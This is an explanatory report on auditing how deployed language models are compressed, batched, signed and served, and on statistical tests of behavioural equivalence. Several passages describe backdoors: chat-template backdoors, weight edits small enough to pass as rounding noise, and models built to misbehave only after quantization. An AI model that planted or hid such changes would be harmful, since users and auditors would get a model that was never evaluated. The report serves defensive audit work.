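# Inference optimization audits for LLM deployments: scope, evidence and reproducibility tests

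## From trained checkpoint to served response: what an audit covers

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training produces a checkpoint, a set of files containing the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. Inference means running the trained model, and the software that does this is called a serving system or inference engine.

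Every request uses computing time, so operators rarely run a trained checkpoint unchanged. They store the weights in fewer bits, remove parts of the network, process many users' requests together and switch to faster software. Developers usually evaluate the model before these changes. According to *QuantiBias* (2026), a benchmark of bias in compressed models, developers test models at full precision but typically deploy them compressed.

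An inference optimization audit reviews what happened between the trained checkpoint and the served response. Its reference point is the approved artifact, the exact model files and settings that the developer evaluated and cleared for release. The serving configuration includes everything besides the weights that shapes an output: precision, cache policy, engine version, hardware, sampling settings, chat template and routing. The auditor works from a release record, which lists the approved artifact, every transformation applied to it and the evidence for each. A complete record that someone can check provides a chain of custody from the published evaluation to the model that answers a request. For commercial services, the public part of that chain is mostly missing.

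"Inference optimization audit" is a descriptive name that no established standard defines. Similar terms mean something else commercially. ActiveWizards' *LLM Cost Audit*, for example, ranks ways to spend less on model calls. The nearest formal procedure comes from hardware benchmarking. MLCommons, the consortium behind the MLPerf speed tests, collects accuracy, performance and compliance-test logs with each submission. Jiang (2022), in *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines*, tells the auditor to compare hardware and software with what the submitter declared, ask what precision the model runs in and how the submitter quantized it, and then rerun the benchmark. Performance should be within about 2% of the submitted figure. One way to catch software that has stored the answers is to remove a layer from the model and run it again. Software that actually runs the model should be about as fast as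 before and much less accurate. These checks apply to a benchmark run, though, and a live service's traffic and software change.

OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes a catalogue of 191 testable requirements for AI systems. As of April 2026, its chapter *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control* requires operators to sign weights, tokenizers and configurations and to check the signatures on loading. After quantization, pruning or distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one), operators must repeat the safety tests on the compressed model and tie the results to that version. This retesting requirement covers changes to the weight files but does not mention the cache or batching.

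### One request through the server

A developer might evaluate and approve a model with 70 billion parameters (weights) in 16-bit precision, which takes two bytes per weight, or 140 gigabytes in all. The operator might then answer users' questions with a version of that model that uses 4-bit weights, an 8-bit KV cache and continuous batching.

The server first applies the chat template, a text pattern that adds markers showing who wrote the question, the system instructions and any earlier turns. A tokenizer then splits the result into tokens and replaces each with a number. Neither step is an optimization, but both can change when an operator converts files for a faster engine. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested compressed coding models from the library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. All 12 builds of one small model, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, lacked a setting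 for splitting text before tokenization, and 6 to 8% of prompt tokens came out different, mostly in indentation and spacing. The 16-bit build solved 16 of 164 programming tasks (9.8%). The model's developers had reported 65.2% on an easier version of the same tasks, using their own prompt. The missing setting may not explain the low score, since 14 builds of other models worked without it, and Patodiya left the cause open.

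The next steps depend on the engine. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes them for vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, based on its code as of August 2025. The request joins a queue, and a scheduler picks which requests to run in the next step. The model then processes the prompt's tokens together in a pass called prefill. In each layer, the attention mechanism computes a key vector and a value vector for every token. For each later token, it compares the token with the earlier keys and draws information from the matching values. The engine stores the key and value vectors in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

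Each pass ends in logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. Sampling turns the scores into a choice. With logits z and temperature T, token i has probability

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A lower temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring tokens. Many services also discard unlikely tokens before drawing: a "top-p" of 0.95 keeps only the likeliest tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. Always taking the highest-scoring token is greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, and it needs no random draw at all.

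The model takes the chosen token as input and computes the next one. This step, called decoding, repeats until the model emits an end marker, the answer reaches its length limit or a stop phrase appears. The engine converts the token numbers to text and sends it to the user. Because each token depends on all the earlier ones, a tiny numerical difference that changes one token can change the rest of the answer.

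### Where the optimizations act

Most of the waste occurs during decoding. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read the entire model from memory, all 140 gigabytes in the example, and it spends much of that time waiting for data. Prefill wastes less because it reads the weights once for all the tokens in the prompt.

Quantization stores numbers or computes with them using fewer bits. At 4 bits, the example's weights shrink to about 35 gigabytes, plus a little for scaling factors. Pruning removes weights, attention heads or whole layers from the trained model. *The LLM Inference Optimization* (Mukherjee, 2026) explains that deleting scattered individual weights makes the file smaller but usually doesn't speed up computation, because ordinary chips multiply by the zeros anyway. Deleting complete heads or layers speeds up both phases.

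The KV cache saves recomputation. For a text of N tokens it cuts the attention work per decoding step from the order of N² to the order of N, according to *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (2026). The price is memory. Suppose the example model has 80 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values of 128 numbers. At 16 bits, every token then occupies

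2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.33 megabytes,

where the first 2 stands for key and value, and a 30,000-token conversation takes almost 10 gigabytes. An 8-bit cache halves that. On a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, 35 of them full of weights, there is room for about nine such conversations instead of four, leaving aside working memory. Operators can also evict cache entries that seem unimportant. A further saving, prefix caching, reuses the entries for an opening that several prompts share, such as a long system instruction.

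Batching lets one reading of the weights serve many users at once. Early systems waited for the slowest request in a batch to finish before admitting new ones. Continuous batching lets a waiting request replace a finished one after any token, as described in *GAUSS* (2026), a paper on simulating model serving. Engines often add chunked prefill, which splits long prompts so that one user's document doesn't delay everyone else's next token.

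Speculative decoding reduces the number of passes through the large model. A draft method that needs less compute proposes several tokens, the large model checks them all in one pass, and an acceptance rule determines which to keep. If the draft method proposes k tokens, one pass can yield up to k + 1.

The remaining optimizations concern how and where the computation runs. Compilation translates the model's operations into faster code for a particular chip, and vLLM can also record a sequence of chip instructions in advance and replay it to avoid the overhead of launching each one. Tensor parallelism splits each layer's computation across several chips, so a model too large for one chip can run. Routing decides which machine answers a request, and in some services which model. It reduces waiting time, or saves money when easy questions go to a smaller model. In the setup Gordic describes,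 a request goes to the copy with the lowest load, where a waiting request counts as much as four running ones, so two identical questions sent a second apart may reach different machines.

### Identity, equivalence and reproducibility

An audit tests three claims about all this, and it's easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

Identity means that the served files are the approved ones or a recorded derivative of them. A matching digest, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, shows that a file hasn't been altered. The 4-bit files in the example can't match the digest of the 16-bit ones, so the operator has to show where the 4-bit files came from. *Signing ML Artifacts* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026) distinguishes integrity claims, which tie a model to a digest and to whoever vouches for it, from provenance claims, which describe the process that made the model.

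Behavioural equivalence means that results stay within a stated margin of those from a reference deployment, a trusted and usually slower installation of the approved artifact. Before testing, the auditor sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest acceptable loss. For example, MLPerf's *Submission Guidelines* require submissions in the stricter "closed" division to keep 99% or 99.9% of the reference accuracy, depending on the task, and allow submitters to alter the weights only by quantization. If the reference scores 80%, the floor is 79.2% or 79.92%. An average can hide changes on individual test items, so auditors also count flips, which are items that one deployment gets right and the other gets wrong. If five answers become wrong and five others become right, the score stays the same but there are ten flips.

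An equivalence margin covers only what the test measures, so an equivalence claim is of little use unless it names its tests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) reports compressed models that passed the quality check, some with improved scores, while their refusal of harmful requests collapsed.

Reproducibility means that someone can replay a request and get the same output. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines it strictly, requiring two requests with the same model, configuration, prompt and initial sampler state to produce bitwise identical logits at every output position both runs reach. Batch invariance is the narrower property that a request gets the same numerical result whatever other requests the engine processes with it.

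Patodiya's study has the clearest case of model files that pass identity and reproducibility checks but still perform badly. Seven of the 305 files tested from the Ollama library solved at most 6 of 164 tasks. Patodiya rebuilt five of them from the developers' original weights, and the weights in every rebuild exactly matched those in the library's file, so the files were uncorrupted and came from the right source. The failures were also reproducible. An outside reader ran one of the files on a different machine with a later Ollama release and got identical output from run to run. The cause was a recipe that compressed the weights without calibration, which uses sample text to show which rounding errors matter most. For one model, calibration alone raised the score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks at three compression levels.

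*QuantiBias* notes that two byte-identical checkpoints can run at different precision, because precision depends partly on the kernels, the small programs that run on the chip.

A deployment can also pass equivalence tests when it fails exact replay. Qin and colleagues ran the same prompts through vLLM's default mode, both individually and in various batches, and only 177 of 296 pairs of logits from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model matched bit for bit. They add that such a mismatch is not necessarily a bug for the intended use. A deployment like that could well stay within a sensible margin on every test, but it would be poorly suited to investigating a single disputed answer.

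Identity can also fail on its own. If an engineer compresses the 70-billion-parameter model again with different calibration text and replaces the files without telling anyone, the new version may score the same and replay perfectly, but nobody has evaluated it and the release record describes a different version. Unannounced replacement also undermines later replays. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that a fixed seed or temperature 0 reduces random variation within one version of a model but does not guarantee that the same version will still be served next month.

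### The transformations compared

In the table, "exact" means mathematically exact. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different logits. Even an exact method therefore needs a test.

| Transformation | What changes | Do the weight files change? | Exact or approximate by design | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight quantization | Bits per weight | Usually; some engines convert on loading | Approximate | Source digest, recipe and calibration data; quality and safety tests on the compressed model |
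| Pruning | Weights, heads or layers disappear | Yes | Approximate | The same, with a list of what the operator removed |
| Lower-precision KV cache | Bits per stored key and value | No | Approximate | Comparison with the reference deployment, including long inputs |
| KV cache eviction | Some earlier tokens drop out of the cache | No | Approximate | Long-input tests that depend on early details |
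| Prefix caching | Stored entries replace a fresh prefill | No | Exact | Logits with an empty and a filled cache |
| Continuous batching, chunked prefill | Grouping and timing of the work | No | Exact | Logits for a request alone, in varied batches and at varied chunk sizes |
| Speculative decoding | Several tokens per pass of the large model | No, though a draft model may join | Exact in distribution under the standard rule | Output distribution with and without it; tests of the acceptance code |
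| Compilation, new engine version | Code that runs the model | No | Usually exact | Logits and task results before and after |
| Tensor parallelism | Number of chips sharing a layer | No, apart from how the operator divides them | Exact | Logits at each number of chips in use |
| Routing | Which copy or model answers | No | Exact only if all destinations are identical | Digest and configuration of every destination; a log of which one answered |

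Under the standard acceptance rule, speculative decoding is "exact in distribution", meaning that it produces each possible answer with the same probability as ordinary sampling from the large model. The same request with the same seed may still get a different answer under the two methods, because speculative decoding uses its random numbers differently.

A change in one row can also lead to changes in others. At 16 bits, the example model needs at least two 80-gigabyte chips and a way to divide the work across them, usually tensor parallelism. At 4 bits, it fits on one chip. An operator who thinks they changed only the weights has probably also changed the number of chips, the kernels and the batch sizes. The auditor can test the finished combination against the reference deployment to see whether users get equivalent behaviour, but has to switch the changes on one at a time to find out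 which one caused a difference.

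## Linking the served model to the approved one

An auditor who can read the operator's disks starts by comparing each file's digest with the one in the release record. The digest is usually computed with SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same digest.

The 70-billion-parameter example might keep its weights in 30 files, called shards, because a single 140-gigabyte file is awkward to handle. Hashing the shards isn't enough, because the tokenizer, chat template and configuration also affect what the model does, and attackers can use them. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites two papers that describe backdoors planted in the chat template without changing the weights.

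### Manifests and signatures

A manifest lists the path and digest of every file in the model. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends one signed manifest for all the files, because separate signatures can become inconsistent and give the recipient more to check. Hashing the manifest gives a root digest, a single number that evaluators can quote in their report to identify everything they tested.

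The main specification is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signature sits in a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage their models. That file holds the list of digests and a digital signature over the whole list. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Signers who don't want to manage keys can use Sigstore, which ties the signature to an ordinary login, such as a Google or GitHub account. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a tool for making and checking these signatures, also records each Sigstore signing in a public log that accepts additions but no edits. A company can monitor the log for signatures that someone else made in its name.

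To verify a model, the tool checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the digests. It hashes files or pieces of files, not individual tensors (the arrays of weights inside them), so verification fails if an engineer saves the same weights in 15 larger shards. A more serious problem is that verification can pass while the server also loads something from outside the signed folder. For example, an operator can supply a chat template at start-up, so the auditor also has to read the start-up command.

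A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed these exact files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model performs well or is fair. The signer can attach claims about such things, but the recipient has to decide whether to believe them. A signature also can't reveal tampering that happened before signing, so the Coalition for Secure AI wants developers to sign when training ends and again at publication.

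A publisher may sign dozens of models, and its signature on an old or unevaluated version is just as valid as its signature on the approved one. Successful verification is therefore weak evidence that the served model is the approved one, and the auditor also needs to compare the root digest with the one in the approval.

### What the server has in memory

A server answers requests using a copy of the weights that it loads into the memory of its graphics chips (GPUs). OpenSSF advises checking signatures each time someone uses a model, and the Coalition for Secure AI advises doing it just before loading. But *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) reports that hashing 100 gigabytes on an ordinary processor can take several minutes. An operator who starts new copies of a model all day therefore has a reason to check only once,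 at download. Someone could then swap the files between the check and the loading. Some servers also send weights straight from storage to the GPU, bypassing the main processor, where checking software normally runs.

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moves the check onto the GPU. It hashes the weights as they arrive in GPU memory and compares the result with a signed record, up to 269 times faster than the paper's CPU baseline. It can produce one digest for the whole model or one for each layer, and the per-layer digests help locate a change. The design assumes that the attacker acts before the weights reach the GPU and that whoever runs the check is honest, so it suits an operator worried about intruders. An auditor who doubts the operator has to run the check personally or rely on hardware attestation, in which the chip produces evidence of what it ran.

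Digests taken in memory need their own reference values because the bytes in memory can differ from the bytes on disk even when nothing is wrong. An engine may merge, reorder or convert tensors as it loads them, and tensor parallelism puts a different slice on each chip. The auditor can get these values by loading the approved files on a trusted machine with the same engine version and number of chips.

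### Rebuilding a quantized model

Digests can't link the 4-bit files to the 16-bit ones, because careful and sabotaged conversions both change the digest. The operator can sign the new files, but as Liu and Tsai point out, a dishonest operator can also sign a backdoored model.

A record of how the operator made the new files, detailed enough for someone else to make them again, replaces the matching hash. The idea comes from ordinary software, where Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, calls a build reproducible if anyone who starts from the same declared source and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical result. More than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, meet that standard. Retraining a large language model to the same standard would be very expensive and perhaps impossible in practice, but an auditor can start from the trained checkpoint and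 repeat only the conversion.

Liu and Tsai write the conversion as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E),

where Q is the quantized file, W the original weights, θ the recipe (which tensors get how many bits), C the calibration data, M the tokenizer, template and other non-weight parts, and E the environment in which the quantization program ran. The auditor runs T again with the recorded inputs and hashes the output. If the record leaves out an input that matters, an honest rebuild can fail to match.

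A survey in August 2026 covered the 200 most-downloaded repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that offer GGUF files, a popular format for running compressed models locally. None of the 198 repositories in scope recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used for the conversion, partly because the format has no field for them. For up to 148 of the 198, the original weights and any calibration file were publicly available, so only the record of the conversion environment was missing.

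They then tried to rebuild a 4-bit file and an 8-bit file from each of four repositories whose publisher discloses more than most. They couldn't reproduce any of the 4-bit files using only the information in the model cards. Two omissions explained most of the failures.

A label such as "Q4_K_M" did not fully specify the compression recipe, because the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision than the standard recipe of that name does. For one small model with 23 compressed versions, using the labels alone reproduced none of the files, while adding the list of tensor types reproduced all 23.

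The other omission was a compiler setting. Some programs compute a·b + c in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. For each block of weights, the quantizer searches for the scaling factor that gives the smallest error. When two candidates almost tie, the extra rounding can change which one the quantizer picks, and therefore which weights it writes. Turning off the one-step method made the 4-bit files identical on the two processor types that Liu and Tsai tested. With it off, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, went from 10.744 to 10.750 in the one model they measured, which is within the noise.

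With both details supplied, seven of the eight files matched exactly on an x86 processor and five of eight on an Arm processor. The file that failed on both processors came from an older release of the quantizer, and the best attempt to rebuild it matched only 170 of its 339 tensors. A failed rebuild therefore does not prove tampering.

Liu and Tsai took the calibration text that one publisher had used and recomputed the importance statistics that guide the rounding. None of the 186 entries matched the original exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but quantizing with the recomputed statistics changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Because naming the calibration text is not enough, the operator has to keep the statistics file and record its digest. Some quantization methods also choose calibration passages at random, and for those the operator has to record the seed.

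#### Accepting a near match

An auditor who accepts a close but inexact rebuild can miss deliberate changes to the weights, even though honest differences are very small. Liu and Tsai found that if the auditor doesn't know the original environment, changes to almost 0.2% of the weights, or about two million edits in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, can pass as ordinary rounding differences. A few well-chosen edits can have a larger effect. By making tiny changes to the weights for one token, they got a model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the change. The IETF proposal described below relies partly on error limits for each layer, and an edit this small could stay within them.

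Rebuilding a random sample of the model has a similar weakness. If an attacker alters m of N blocks and the auditor rebuilds k blocks at random, the chance of catching at least one altered block is at least

1 − e^(−km/N).

The example model has about 273 million blocks of 256 weights each. If 100 blocks were altered, the auditor would need to rebuild about 8 million blocks, or 3%, for a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. If only one block were altered, the auditor would have to rebuild 95% of the model for the same chance. Since quantization takes far less computing than training, it makes more sense to rebuild everything.

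An exact match between the rebuilt model and the served model does not show that the inputs to the build were good. Attackers can prepare a full-precision model that seems harmless but misbehaves once it is quantized. Rebuilding from that model reproduces the attack, so the auditor also has to test the quantized model's behaviour.

It's unclear how far the results carry over to large commercial services. Liu and Tsai tested only llama.cpp, which quantizes on CPUs, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. They didn't test GPTQ or AWQ, two common methods that run on GPUs and may not give identical output every time. An operator who uses one of these could run the conversion twice before promising an exact rebuild. If the two outputs differ, an outside rebuild can't show whether the served model came from the approved one, and hardware attestation of the original run may be the only substitute.

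### A sample release record

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for part of the release record. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, which hasn't adopted it. The March version has signed entries for the source weights, the quantization method, the tool and its digest, the resulting file and the error in each layer. Its sample entry for quantization has no field for calibration data. Liu and Tsai reviewed a later version along with other signing and documentation standards, and found none that requires the calibration file or a description of the environment that would let another person recreate it.

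A fuller record for the 70-billion-parameter model could look like this. All the values are invented, and the digests are shortened.

| Field | Sample entry | What the auditor does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 70B assistant, release 14, in service from October 12, 2026 | Finds which requests the record covers |
| Approved artifact | Root digest 9f3c…a1: 30 weight shards at 16 bits, tokenizer, chat template, configuration | Checks it against the signed manifest |
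| Evaluation | Report 2026-31, carried out on 9f3c…a1 | Confirms that the evaluators tested these files |
| Transformation 1: weight quantization | Parent 9f3c…a1; 4 bits in groups of 128 weights, output layer at 8 bits; list of all tensor types attached | Repeats the conversion |
| Quantization tool | Version 2.3.1, digest c58d…07; compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings attached | Recreates the environment |
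| Calibration | 512 text passages, digest e210…9b; seed 1234; statistics file 4ac6…f3 | Reuses the same statistics file |
| Derived artifact | Root digest b7e9…52: eight weight shards; tokenizer and template unchanged | Compares it with the server's files |
| Rebuild | Outside auditor, October 5, 2026; all eight shards match | Decides whether to repeat the rebuild |
| Transformation 2: KV cache | 8-bit keys and values, no eviction, prefix caching on | Chooses long-input tests |
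| Transformation 3: batching | Continuous, up to 64 requests; prefill in chunks of 2,048 tokens | Tests requests alone and in batches |
| Engine and hardware | Software image 1d84…c6; driver version; one 80-gigabyte chip per copy | Sets up an identical server |
| Sampling and routing | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95; 12 identical copies, no fallback model | Looks for copies or models not listed |
| Digests in memory | One per layer, taken on a trusted machine with the same engine | Compares them with a running copy |
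| Behaviour tests | Quality, refusals and long inputs, each with its margin and result | Checks the equivalence claim |
| Public name | Snapshot "assistant-70b-2026-10-12"; the alias "assistant-70b" points to it from October 12 | Connects a customer's logs to the record |
| Approval | Signatures of the release engineer and the safety lead; replaces release 13 | Knows whom to ask |

The parent digest links the approval, the evaluation and the first transformation because it appears in all three. If an operator starts the conversion from a different checkpoint, the digests won't match. If the operator only upgrades the engine, the first six rows and the rebuild stay the same, but the engine row, the digests in memory and the behaviour tests need new entries. Whether the upgrade also requires a new evaluation is a separate decision.

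An operator who considers some of this confidential can show the full record to an auditor and publish only its digest. The auditor can then detect any later change to the record.

### Aliases, snapshots and the public record

Customers of a hosted model can't hash its files and usually have only the model name that the service returns. Some names are snapshot identifiers, which refer to one fixed version. Others are aliases, which the provider can point at a newer version at any time. DeepSeek's public release notes list ten releases behind the alias "deepseek-chat" over nineteen months. A program that used that name throughout would have changed models repeatedly without any change to its code.

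In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard, which measures how much outsiders can learn about such changes. It covers nine companies that offer their own models and seven hosting services. The main questionnaire has 29 questions about topics such as version names, change logs and safety evaluations, and four other questions apply only to the hosting services. The nine companies averaged 44.4% of the maximum score, with Meta lowest at 21.6% and Cohere highest at 62.9%.

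All nine put a version or date in their model identifiers. Five document a snapshot that customers can pin, so they can keep requesting that exact version. Two publish a list of which snapshot each alias currently points to. Seven publish numerical safety results. But none gives outsiders a way to trace an API response to the evaluation of the model that produced it, so Abraham and Bucknall found no complete chain of custody.

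OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The API offered dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card doesn't identify which snapshot produced the scores. Anthropic came closest to providing this link. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, although some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Customers still have only the provider's word that the API is serving the named snapshot.

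The hosting services show that more disclosure is feasible. Together AI was the only one of the seven to publish the precision at which it serves each model. It lists OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq served the same weights without disclosing the precision. Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can note the hash and request the same version months later. This is the best public link in the sample, although the customer still relies on Replicate to run the requested version.

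Abraham and Bucknall used only public documents and ordinary API access. One person scored the companies and a co-author audited the evidence behind each score, but nobody did a second, independent scoring, so another rater might have given somewhat different totals. The zeros are more reliable than the averages because the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting a zero. The scores don't show what providers record internally, so a company could keep a signed record like the one above for every release and still score zero on these questions if it published none of them.

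*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, reviewed 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts) and reached the same conclusion. No provider's public documentation met the paper's full chain-of-custody test, which requires identifiers for the evaluated and served versions and a clear account of when a change in behaviour leads to re-evaluation or limits earlier safety claims.

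The paper also reports four small probes of live services. They examined safety responses that redirect the user without refusing, DeepSeek V3 across different endpoints, different languages within a single deployment, and fixed prompts repeated under deterministic settings for 30 days. Behaviour varied in all four. The language result doesn't imply a change of model, since one fixed model can easily respond differently in French and in English. The DeepSeek comparison and the 30-day test bear more directly on the served model's identity, but different weights, lower precision, a new system prompt or a moderation filter could each produce such differences. The paper doesn't attribute them to any one cause, because no public record ties the services to a particular artifact. Statistical checks from outside can detect a difference, but identifying what differs requires the operator's records.

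## Measuring whether two deployments behave the same

A successful rebuild shows where the 4-bit files came from, but not how good the model's output is. To test that, an auditor sends the same inputs to the reference deployment and the optimized one and compares the results.

### Why equal averages aren't enough

The simplest way to compare two deployments is by their average scores, and until recently most papers on compression relied on this. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six ways of quantizing language models on seven benchmarks in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. Average accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original models', but up to 13.6% of answers flipped, meaning they changed from correct to incorrect or from incorrect to correct.

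Flips for the worse and for the better can cancel because models are usually less confident in their wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes those more easily. If right and wrong answers were equally easy to change, random damage would probably spoil more answers than it repaired, since a multiple-choice question has one right option and several wrong ones. In Llama 2 70B, the gap in probability between the first and second choice averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the correct answers and 13.2% of the incorrect ones, and some of those incorrect answers became correct.

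*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collects 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two models had identical scores in 145 comparisons, but 128 of those contained flips, meaning answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 questions went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right.

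Counting flips requires running the same items on both deployments. This also makes the comparison more precise, because neither deployment can get an easier set of questions by luck. If there is no real difference in accuracy, the variance of the measured difference is f/N, where f is the flip rate and N is the number of items. With separate sets of N questions, it would be 2a(1 − a)/N, where a is the accuracy. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) calculate in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that using the same items cuts the variance to a fifth when accuracy is 50% and the flip rate is 10%.

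### Logits, items and full tasks

The auditor can compare deployments at three levels. The cheapest is the logits. Both deployments read the same text, usually an answer from the reference, and the auditor records the probabilities that each gives to the next token at every position. (If each wrote its own answer, they would be continuing different texts after the first difference.) The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence,

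D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · ln(P(i)/Q(i)),

where P(i) is the reference's probability for token i and Q(i) is the optimized model's. The sum runs over the vocabulary, and the auditor averages the result over all positions. It is zero only if the probabilities are identical.

KL divergence is sensitive but hard to interpret. If the reference model gives the only two possible tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the optimized model gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.037 and greedy decoding still picks the same token. If the probabilities change from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the divergence is only 0.0008, but greedy decoding picks the other token.

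*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) tested 802 altered copies of 19 models. The share of positions where the top token changed grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, but the multiplier ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 depending on the model and the text. An average divergence of 0.01 could therefore mean a different top token at 1.3% of positions or at 5.7%, so a KL limit that suits one model may not suit another. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, is a much better guide to the share of changed tokens. It was typically within a few percent of that share, though the match was worse on code for two models.

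Neither measure shows whether the changes make the output worse. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, found that KL divergence mainly reflects how much two models disagree, and only weakly which of them is right. In Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), a 3-bit model disagreed with its original more often in English prose than on hard mathematics and programming problems, but its quality fell less in prose (0.5 points on a seven-point scale, versus 1.1). Swapping one word for another rarely ruins an explanation the way a wrong digit can ruin a calculation. Comparing logits is best for catching a broken conversion before running longer tests.

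At the second level, the auditor scores each item as a pass or a failure and counts flips. Most of the statistics below apply to this level.

The third level is the full task, such as a long chain of reasoning or a job that requires tools. A test that checks only one token of each answer can't detect errors that build up over thousands of tokens. For an agent, the auditor checks the outcome, such as whether the customer got the right refund, and reads the log of actions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in logs from a customer-service benchmark, and that the final accuracy scores didn't reveal this. Each task counts as one item, however many steps it has.

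The auditor should compare the deployments separately at every reasoning setting users can get. Operators do shorten or disable reasoning to save money, and a change in behavior may be visible at one setting but not another. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a model on data with varying shares of harmful medical advice. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked almost unchanged until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning switched off, the shift grew steadily with the harmful share. Kaplan changed the model by training, not by inference optimization.

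### A worked example: lost refusals

Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 harmful prompts to both deployments. The reference deployment refuses 970. The optimized deployment answers 18 of those 970 and refuses 6 that the reference answered.

| | Optimized model refuses | Optimized model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reference refuses | 952 | 18 |
| Reference answers | 6 | 24 |

The flip rate is 24 in 1,000, or 2.4%. The optimized model refuses 958 prompts, a net loss of 12, or 1.2 points.

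McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the flips. If the optimization had made the model neither better nor worse at refusing, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The statistic is

(18 − 6)² / (18 + 6) = 6.0,

and chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact one-sided version, which asks how often 24 tosses would give 18 heads or more. The answer is 1.1%, so the loss is probably real.

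To see how large it might be, the auditor needs the standard error of the difference:

√(18 + 6 − (18 − 6)²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.49 points.

The 95% interval is 1.2 ± 1.96 × 0.49, or about 0.2 to 2.2 points.

The optimized model counts as non-inferior only if the upper end of that interval lies below the margin. The result passes a 3-point margin and fails a 1-point margin. McNemar's test shows that the model got worse even though it passes the 3-point margin, and the interval shows that the loss is probably less than 3 points. The true loss could still be under 1 point, for example 0.5, even though the result fails the 1-point margin.

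If the auditor had used a different set of 1,000 prompts for each deployment and got the same totals, the standard error would have been 0.83 points and the interval about −0.4 to 2.8. This interval includes zero, so the auditor would have missed the loss.

### "No significant difference" and sample size

A small test can make almost any model look equivalent. Suppose the auditor above had used only 100 prompts and found two lost refusals and one gained. McNemar's test would show no significant difference. But the confidence interval for the net loss would run from roughly −2 to 4 points, so 100 prompts would be too few to rule out a loss larger than the 3-point margin.

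About 71% of the comparisons that Singh collected neither show a detectable difference nor support equivalence within 2 points. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original. None had a margin stated in advance, and none came with item results for the tasks in question, so outsiders couldn't redo the paired test. However, ten of the 11 claims with enough information to check had enough items for a 2-point margin by Singh's formula.

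The auditor has to set the margin before seeing the data, because anyone who has seen an upper limit of 2.2 points can pick a margin of 2.5 and declare the models equivalent. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) discloses that its 3-point margin was chosen after the data were seen, and that its verdicts hold for the narrow range of margins from 2.6 to 3.1 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats limits found without a preset margin as exclusion bounds. In the refusal example, an auditor who had set no margin could still report that losses above 2.2 points are unlikely, but couldn't call the models equivalent.

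The number of items depends on the expected flip rate f and the margin m:

N ≈ 7.8 × f / m².

At a flip rate of 2.4%, the 95% interval test needs about 210 prompts for a 3-point margin and about 1,900 for a 1-point margin. These prompt counts give a model that has lost nothing an 80% chance of passing. If the optimized model really loses half a point, the 1-point margin needs about 7,500 prompts, because only half a point of it is left.

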